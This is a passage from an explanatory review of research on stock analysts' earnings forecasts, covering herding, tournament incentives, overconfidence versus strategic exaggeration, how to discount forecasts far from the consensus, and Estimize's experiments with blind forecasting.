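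Moving to a new firm also seems to make analysts more cautious. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found strong herding after analysts changed employers, possibly because the workplace was unfamiliar, but no significant effect on accuracy overall. The analysts could have been protecting their reputations with new managers, or lost colleagues and sources who had given them private information. The accuracy result does not distinguish between these explanations, since holding back moderately reduces accuracy only slightly.

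### Analysts who are behind at mid-year

*Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, by Yin and Zhang, studied two yearly competitions, one for places on *Institutional Investor*'s all-star list and one for shares of a firm's bonus pool. Analysts behind halfway through the year have little to lose from a risky forecast, while those ahead want to keep their lead. Losing NBA teams behave similarly, taking about 20% of their shots from three-point range in the first three quarters but about 33% with three minutes left.

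Using quarterly forecasts from 1991 to 2007, Yin and Zhang ranked analysts by their accuracy in the first half of the year and measured how much more often their forecasts were bold, by Clement and Tse's definition, in the second half. The odds of becoming bolder were 17% lower for analysts with the highest possible score in their industry than for those with the lowest, and 27% lower when they compared analysts within the same brokerage. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts, later in the year, and in years when the gap between high and low pay was wider. Increases in boldness were less informative when they came from analysts who were behind than when they came from leaders.

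If success made analysts overconfident, the leaders should become bolder, the opposite of the tournament result. That result is therefore some of the most direct evidence that incentives matter.

However, the ranking partly reflects which companies an analyst covers. The industry score multiplies the analyst's accuracy for each company by that company's share of the industry's market value, then adds these up. An analyst who is the most accurate on a single company worth 5% of the industry scores 0.05, while an analyst with middling accuracy on companies worth 40% of the industry scores 0.20. The average score was 0.15 in the industry ranking and 0.05 in the brokerage ranking, so many of the "losers" may have covered few or small companies. The 17% and 27% changes in odds are for a move from a score of 0 to a score of 1. For a more typical difference of 0.1, the odds change by only about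 2% or 3%.

### If accuracy hardly affects pay

Most of these career theories assume that analysts gain from being accurate, or at least more accurate than others. But accuracy came last among the influences on pay in Brown and colleagues' survey. Drake and colleagues also note that Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), using pay records from one large investment bank, found no significant link between accuracy and pay.

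The rewards for winning were still large. According to Yin and Zhang, the same pay records show that all-stars earned 61% more than comparable analysts from 1998 to 2005. Analysts at the 90th percentile of pay earned about 2.6 times as much as those at the 10th percentile in 1990 and 6.1 times as much in 2000. Analysts therefore do compete for these rewards, but clients judge them mostly on things like industry knowledge and service. An analyst may use an unusual forecast to start conversations with clients, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

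This weakens theories in which analysts exaggerate to be the most accurate, such as the theory that they compete to forecast the exact number. It is less of a problem for theories in which they exaggerate to generate trading or please managers, and may even support them, since analysts have little to lose by exaggerating if nobody cuts their pay for the resulting errors.

Accuracy can matter for careers without affecting annual pay. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1999) found that analysts were more likely to lose their jobs when their accuracy fell relative to their peers'. A firm may require its analysts to be reasonably accurate and then pay them for other things. Analysts well above that minimum would have little reason to care about small errors, while beginners and those just above it would have good reason to stay near the consensus. Neither the survey nor the pay records test this directly,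 and the pay records come from only one bank.

### Telling overconfidence from strategy

Researchers could separate the explanations more easily if they knew what analysts believed. They could ask analysts for a second, confidential forecast and pay them only for its accuracy. An overconfident analyst who published $1.10 would submit $1.10 again, while a strategic one whose real estimate was $1.05 would submit $1.05. Nobody has done this on a large scale with stock analysts. Marinovic and colleagues propose comparing anonymous surveys of economic forecasters with surveys that name them, but the comparison would fail if forecasters sent the same numbers to both.

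Analysts' own estimates of their uncertainty would also help. If an analyst says that earnings will be within 5 cents of the forecast 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, the analyst is overconfident. Broer and Kohlhas could check economic forecasters this way, but I/B/E/S records only one number for each stock analyst's forecast.

Another approach is to study cases where analysts' rewards change but their information does not. A strategic analyst should exaggerate less after an employer stops basing pay on trading commissions, while an overconfident one should forecast as before. Chen and Jiang looked for a similar effect by comparing analysts with different incentives, but those analysts also differed in other ways, such as the companies they covered. Even if only the rewards changed, the test might not distinguish incentives from overconfidence, because in Banerjee and colleagues'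 model of wishful thinking, analysts become more overconfident when they lose less from mistakes.

Some distortions may come from neither overconfidence nor strategy. In BYU News' *BYU study shows stock analysts unintentionally distort forecasts*, the researcher Steve Glover says analysts bend their earnings forecasts to fit recommendations they have already made, mostly without meaning to. An analyst who has told clients to buy a share may read ambiguous news about the company too favourably. The same distortion would appear in a confidential forecast, which would rule out strategy. But the analyst might still estimate the forecast's uncertainty reasonably well, so a researcher who tested only for overconfidence would find nothing wrong.

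## How much weight should a forecast far from the consensus get?

Investors can correct an exaggerated forecast by moving it closer to the consensus. They don't need to know whether the analyst was overconfident or wanted attention, because the forecast is too far from the consensus in both cases.

### Discounting one forecast

An analyst who gives private information a weight of k instead of the efficient weight, h, ends up k/h times as far from the consensus as the evidence justifies. The best estimate of earnings is therefore

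consensus + (h/k) × (forecast − consensus)

Suppose h is 0.25 and k is 0.5, so h/k is 0.5. If the analyst forecasts $1.10 and the consensus is $1.00, the best estimate is $1.05. If the analyst holds back and k is only 0.125, h/k is 2, and a forecast of $1.025 also implies a best estimate of $1.05.

Investors can't observe h or k, but they can calculate h/k from Chen and Jiang's overshoot test, where the slope is 1 − h/k. The slope for all forecasts is 0.19, so an investor should keep 81% of a forecast's distance from the consensus. This adjustment also corrects for noise, which raises the slope just as exaggeration does.

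### Different discounts for good and bad news

Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, a London School of Economics paper, found that no single discount works for all forecasts far from the consensus. The study used 1,178,425 forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1993 to 2001 and did not assume a straight-line relationship between forecasts and earnings. For a company with a $40 share price and a consensus of 40 cents, earnings averaged 39.3 cents when the analyst agreed with the consensus. They averaged 2 cents more when the analyst forecast 50 cents and 13 cents less when the analyst forecast 30 cents.

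An investor who moved 75% of the way from the consensus to the forecast in both cases would expect earnings to be 7.5 cents higher after the good forecast and 7.5 cents lower after the bad one. Both estimates would be about 5.5 cents too high. Chen and Jiang's separate slopes for forecasts above and below the consensus imply earnings 2.5 cents higher and 11.4 cents lower, which is similar to Blanes i Vidal's figures. The two studies cover many of the same years, so this is not independent confirmation.

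The analyst's past forecasts for the company also matter. Blanes i Vidal sorted analysts into five groups by how often those forecasts had been too high, giving recent ones more weight. The table shows what followed a forecast 10 cents from the consensus.

| Forecast | Earnings | Share price that day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents below, average analyst | 13 cents lower | −0.70% |
| 10 cents above, average analyst | 2 cents higher | +0.15% |
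| 10 cents above, analyst least often too high | 6.8 cents higher | +0.27% |
| 10 cents above, analyst most often too high | 2 cents lower | +0.02% |

Investors seem to have applied roughly the right discounts. They reacted much less to good news than to bad, and hardly at all to good news from analysts who had usually been too optimistic.

In these figures, the consensus was the average of forecasts from the last day on which any analyst had issued one, so it was probably often a single analyst's number. The discounts may not be exactly the same for an investor who measures distance from the average of 20 forecasts.

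### Why the average is not the best summary

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) showed in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that a simple average of analysts' forecasts gives too much weight to what all the analysts know and too little to what each knows privately.

Suppose the public evidence points to $1.00, and six analysts have independent private signals that average $1.20. The public evidence is three times as precise as each signal, so each analyst correctly gives the signal a weight of 0.25. The average forecast is $1.05. But the six signals together are twice as precise as the public evidence, so someone who saw everything would forecast

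(3 × $1.00 + 6 × $1.20) / 9 = $1.13

This is the same effect that lets a consensus underreact when none of its members do.

If all six analysts exaggerate, their average forecast becomes more accurate. The next table shows this for a public estimate with a typical error of 5.8 cents and signals with a typical error of 10 cents.

| Weight each analyst gives the signal | Average forecast | Typical error of one forecast | Typical error of the average |
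|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (efficient for one analyst) | $1.05 | 5.0 cents | 4.4 cents |
| 0.50 | $1.10 | 5.8 cents | 3.5 cents |
| 0.67 | $1.13 | 6.9 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 1.00 | $1.20 | 10.0 cents | 4.1 cents |

Doubling the efficient weight makes each forecast about 15% less accurate and the average about 20% more accurate. Even analysts who ignore the public evidence produce a better average than six efficient ones. A habit that makes each forecast less accurate can therefore make the average more accurate. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, reached the same conclusion about contests in which the closest forecast wins a prize. Contestants exaggerate their private information, and their average is more accurate than if they had been truthful.

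The median has the same problem. If all six signals were exactly $1.20, every efficient forecast would be $1.05 and so would the median. Satopää (2017) proves in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that if forecasters use their information accurately, a summary that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts cannot, in practice, use everything they know. In Satopää's example, two doctors each put a patient's chance of being healthy at 90%, one after seeing only a scan and the other after seeing only a blood test. Any average is 90%, but the two results together should make the patient more than 90% confident. If half of such patients are healthy and the tests' errors are independent, the chance is about 99%.

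Kim and colleagues suggest adding a positive multiple of the latest change in the average forecast to the average itself. In the example, the average rose from $1.00 to $1.05, and adding 1.67 times that change gives $1.13. For real forecasts, the right multiple is the coefficient from regressing the consensus's error on its latest revision. Banerjee and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.107 for one-year earnings forecasts, so if the consensus rises by 10 cents, the investor should add only about 1 cent. Real analysts probably share much of their information, and exaggeration may already have corrected part of the problem, which would help explain why the coefficient is so small. For forecasts three or more years ahead, the coefficient was −0.294, so adding a positive multiple of the change would make the estimate worse.

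In *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, Crowe (2010) found the same problem in forecasts of economic growth for many countries. The consensus gave too much weight to old public information, although the individual forecasters were not irrational. A simple adjustment reduced forecast errors by 5%.

### Hiding other people's forecasts

If averaging forecasts loses some of analysts' private information, hiding their forecasts from each other might help. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' earnings. About a third of the 2,516 users they studied were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in the technology industry. The site recorded whether users had opened the page with the current consensus and other people's forecasts before making their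 own.

In 30,429 forecasts from 2012 to 2015, the overshoot slope was 0.42 for users who had not looked at the page and 0.15 for those who had. By the discount formula, an investor should keep 58% of a forecast's distance from the consensus if the user had not looked at the page and 85% if the user had. When Da and Huang compared forecasts for the same earnings report, users who had looked also made smaller errors, by about 0.7 cents.

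But the consensus was worse when more users had looked. For each report, Da and Huang averaged the two groups' forecasts separately, and the average of those who had not looked was closer to actual earnings 59% of the time. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Suppose a company earns $1.00 and two users forecast $1.06 and $0.98. Their average is 2 cents too high. If they had seen each other's forecasts, they might have chosen $1.04 and $1.02. The average squared error falls from 20 to 10, but diversity falls from 16 to 1, and the average is now 3 cents too high.

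Users may have looked at the page because they knew little about the company, which would also make their average worse. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment in 2015 with Estimize, which hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users but still showed them the Wall Street consensus. They paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to actual earnings than the paired forecasts' average in 62 of 103 cases. Chance alone would produce at least 62 about 2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than the paper's reported probability of less than 0.01% implies.

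In the pilot, which covered 13 companies, users made blind forecasts and could revise them after the site showed them the other forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the ten improvements were tiny. For Apple, the blind average was off by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. The ten improvements add up to 3.2 cents, as do the two losses, so hiding the forecasts made the average more accurate for most companies but left the total error about the same.

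Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% of the time after the switch. The improvement was about nine percentage points when there were ten or fewer forecasts and four points when there were more than 30. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, so the experiment is better evidence that hiding forecasts helps than this comparison is.

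Wall Street analysts could not easily do the same, because they publish to clients throughout the quarter. Their clients also usually want the most accurate individual forecast, and an analyst produces that by reading other analysts' forecasts.

### Value from a different kind of forecast

To study diversity among Wall Street analysts, Drake and colleagues compared companies whose forecasts came from few of their five analyst types with companies whose forecasts came from many. Forecasts from more types were more spread out, and their consensus was more accurate.

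They estimate that an analyst of a new type adds 44% more accuracy than one of an existing type, but their detailed calculation implies a larger difference. For a company with seven analysts of three types, adding an eighth of an existing type improves the accuracy score by 0.020, while adding one of a new type improves it by 0.044, or 2.2 times as much. Both improvements are small next to the average score of −0.54, where zero would be perfect.

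Independent forecasts had an average error about half that of Quant forecasts. Some of this difference could reflect which companies each type covers. Comparing each company with its own average, Drake and colleagues found that an Independent forecast improved the consensus by 75% more than a Quant forecast. They also report a fourfold difference, but that figure compares equal percentage increases in the number of forecasts. Independent forecasts are about three times as common, so the same percentage increase adds more of them. The 75% figure is therefore the better guide to the value of one extra forecast.

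A forecast based on different evidence adds more to a group of forecasts than one that merely gives a different number. A forecast far from the consensus may just be careless, and an independent forecast can still be close to the consensus.

### When the rules fail

The discount formula assumes that the consensus is up to date. Suppose the other forecasts average $1.00 but all predate this morning's sales report, which justifies raising each by 10 cents. An analyst who forecasts $1.10 has used only public news, and the right estimate is $1.10. Halving the forecast's distance from the old average would give $1.05. Investors should therefore update the consensus before judging how far a forecast is from it. *On the Weighting of Individual Analyst Forecasts in the Consensus* (2007) estimates the benefit of a similar adjustment, weighting forecasts from the last sixty days before the earnings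 report by their age, the size of the brokerage and the analyst's experience. Compared with a simple average, this reduced the squared error by 3% with four forecasts and 15% with 20, which makes the typical error about 1.5% and 8% smaller.

Moving the average further from the public estimate helps only if analysts know different things. If all six analysts in the example had heard the same hint from management, they would share one signal, and the best estimate would be $1.05, not $1.13. If the errors in their signals had a correlation of 0.5, the best estimate would be $1.07, and doubling the weight on the signal would make the average slightly worse, with a typical error of 4.8 cents instead of 4.7. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends only a small adjustment for people who work closely together and a large one for forecasts from very different sources.

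People find it hard to judge how much of their information others also have. In the experiments in *Did You See What I Saw?* (Kwasnica, Velthuis and Williams, 2019), participants chose one of two sources of information about an imaginary company and forecast its earnings. They then saw another person's forecast, without knowing which source that person had used, and revised their own. They generally revised too little, mostly because they underestimated how much the other forecast revealed about that person's information. Investors may therefore ignore useful forecasts as well as trust exaggerated ones.

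When only a few analysts cover a company, both corrections change. With two analysts instead of six, the best estimate in the example is $1.08. The consensus is also less precise, so an unusual forecast should get more weight. If the consensus has a typical error of 10 cents instead of 5.8, the efficient weight on an equally precise signal is 0.5. The analyst who uses that weight and forecasts $1.10 is then not exaggerating, so the investor should not discount the forecast.

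Discounts estimated from old data can also be badly wrong. An investor who estimated h/k for one efficient analyst from 20 past forecasts (five years of quarterly reports) would typically be off by about 0.4, so the estimate could easily be 0.5 or 1.5 when the right answer is 1. Finding the best analyst and ignoring the rest doesn't help much either. Drake and colleagues found that knowing which analyst made a forecast for a company explained only 5.6% of the variation in analysts' accuracy rankings. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) cites this kind of estimation uncertainty as a reason to weight analysts equally, since equal weights don't have to be estimated.

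Estimating one discount for thousands of analysts avoids most of this uncertainty, but analysts' behaviour can change. Blanes i Vidal's figures come from the 1990s and early 2000s. Since then, optimism in quarterly forecasts has faded, and most large companies now beat the consensus. An investor who still expects earnings to be 13 cents below the consensus when an analyst forecasts 10 cents below it may now be too pessimistic.

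Investors who only want to know whether a report was good or bad news can count forecasts instead of estimating how much to discount an extreme one. Chiang, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *When everyone misses on the same side*, subtract the share of forecasts above actual earnings from the share below. Suppose four analysts forecast $0.98, $0.99, $1.00 and $1.01, a fifth forecasts $1.30 to please managers, and the company earns $1.05. Earnings are slightly below the average forecast of $1.056, but four of the five forecasts were too low, so the measure is +0.6. For annual results from 1983 to 2011, this measure explained 4.1% of the variation in share returns around the announcement, compared with 2.8% for the ranked difference between earnings and the consensus. Counting every forecast equally protects against bias, but it also ignores how far from the consensus an analyst with real information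 expected earnings to be.
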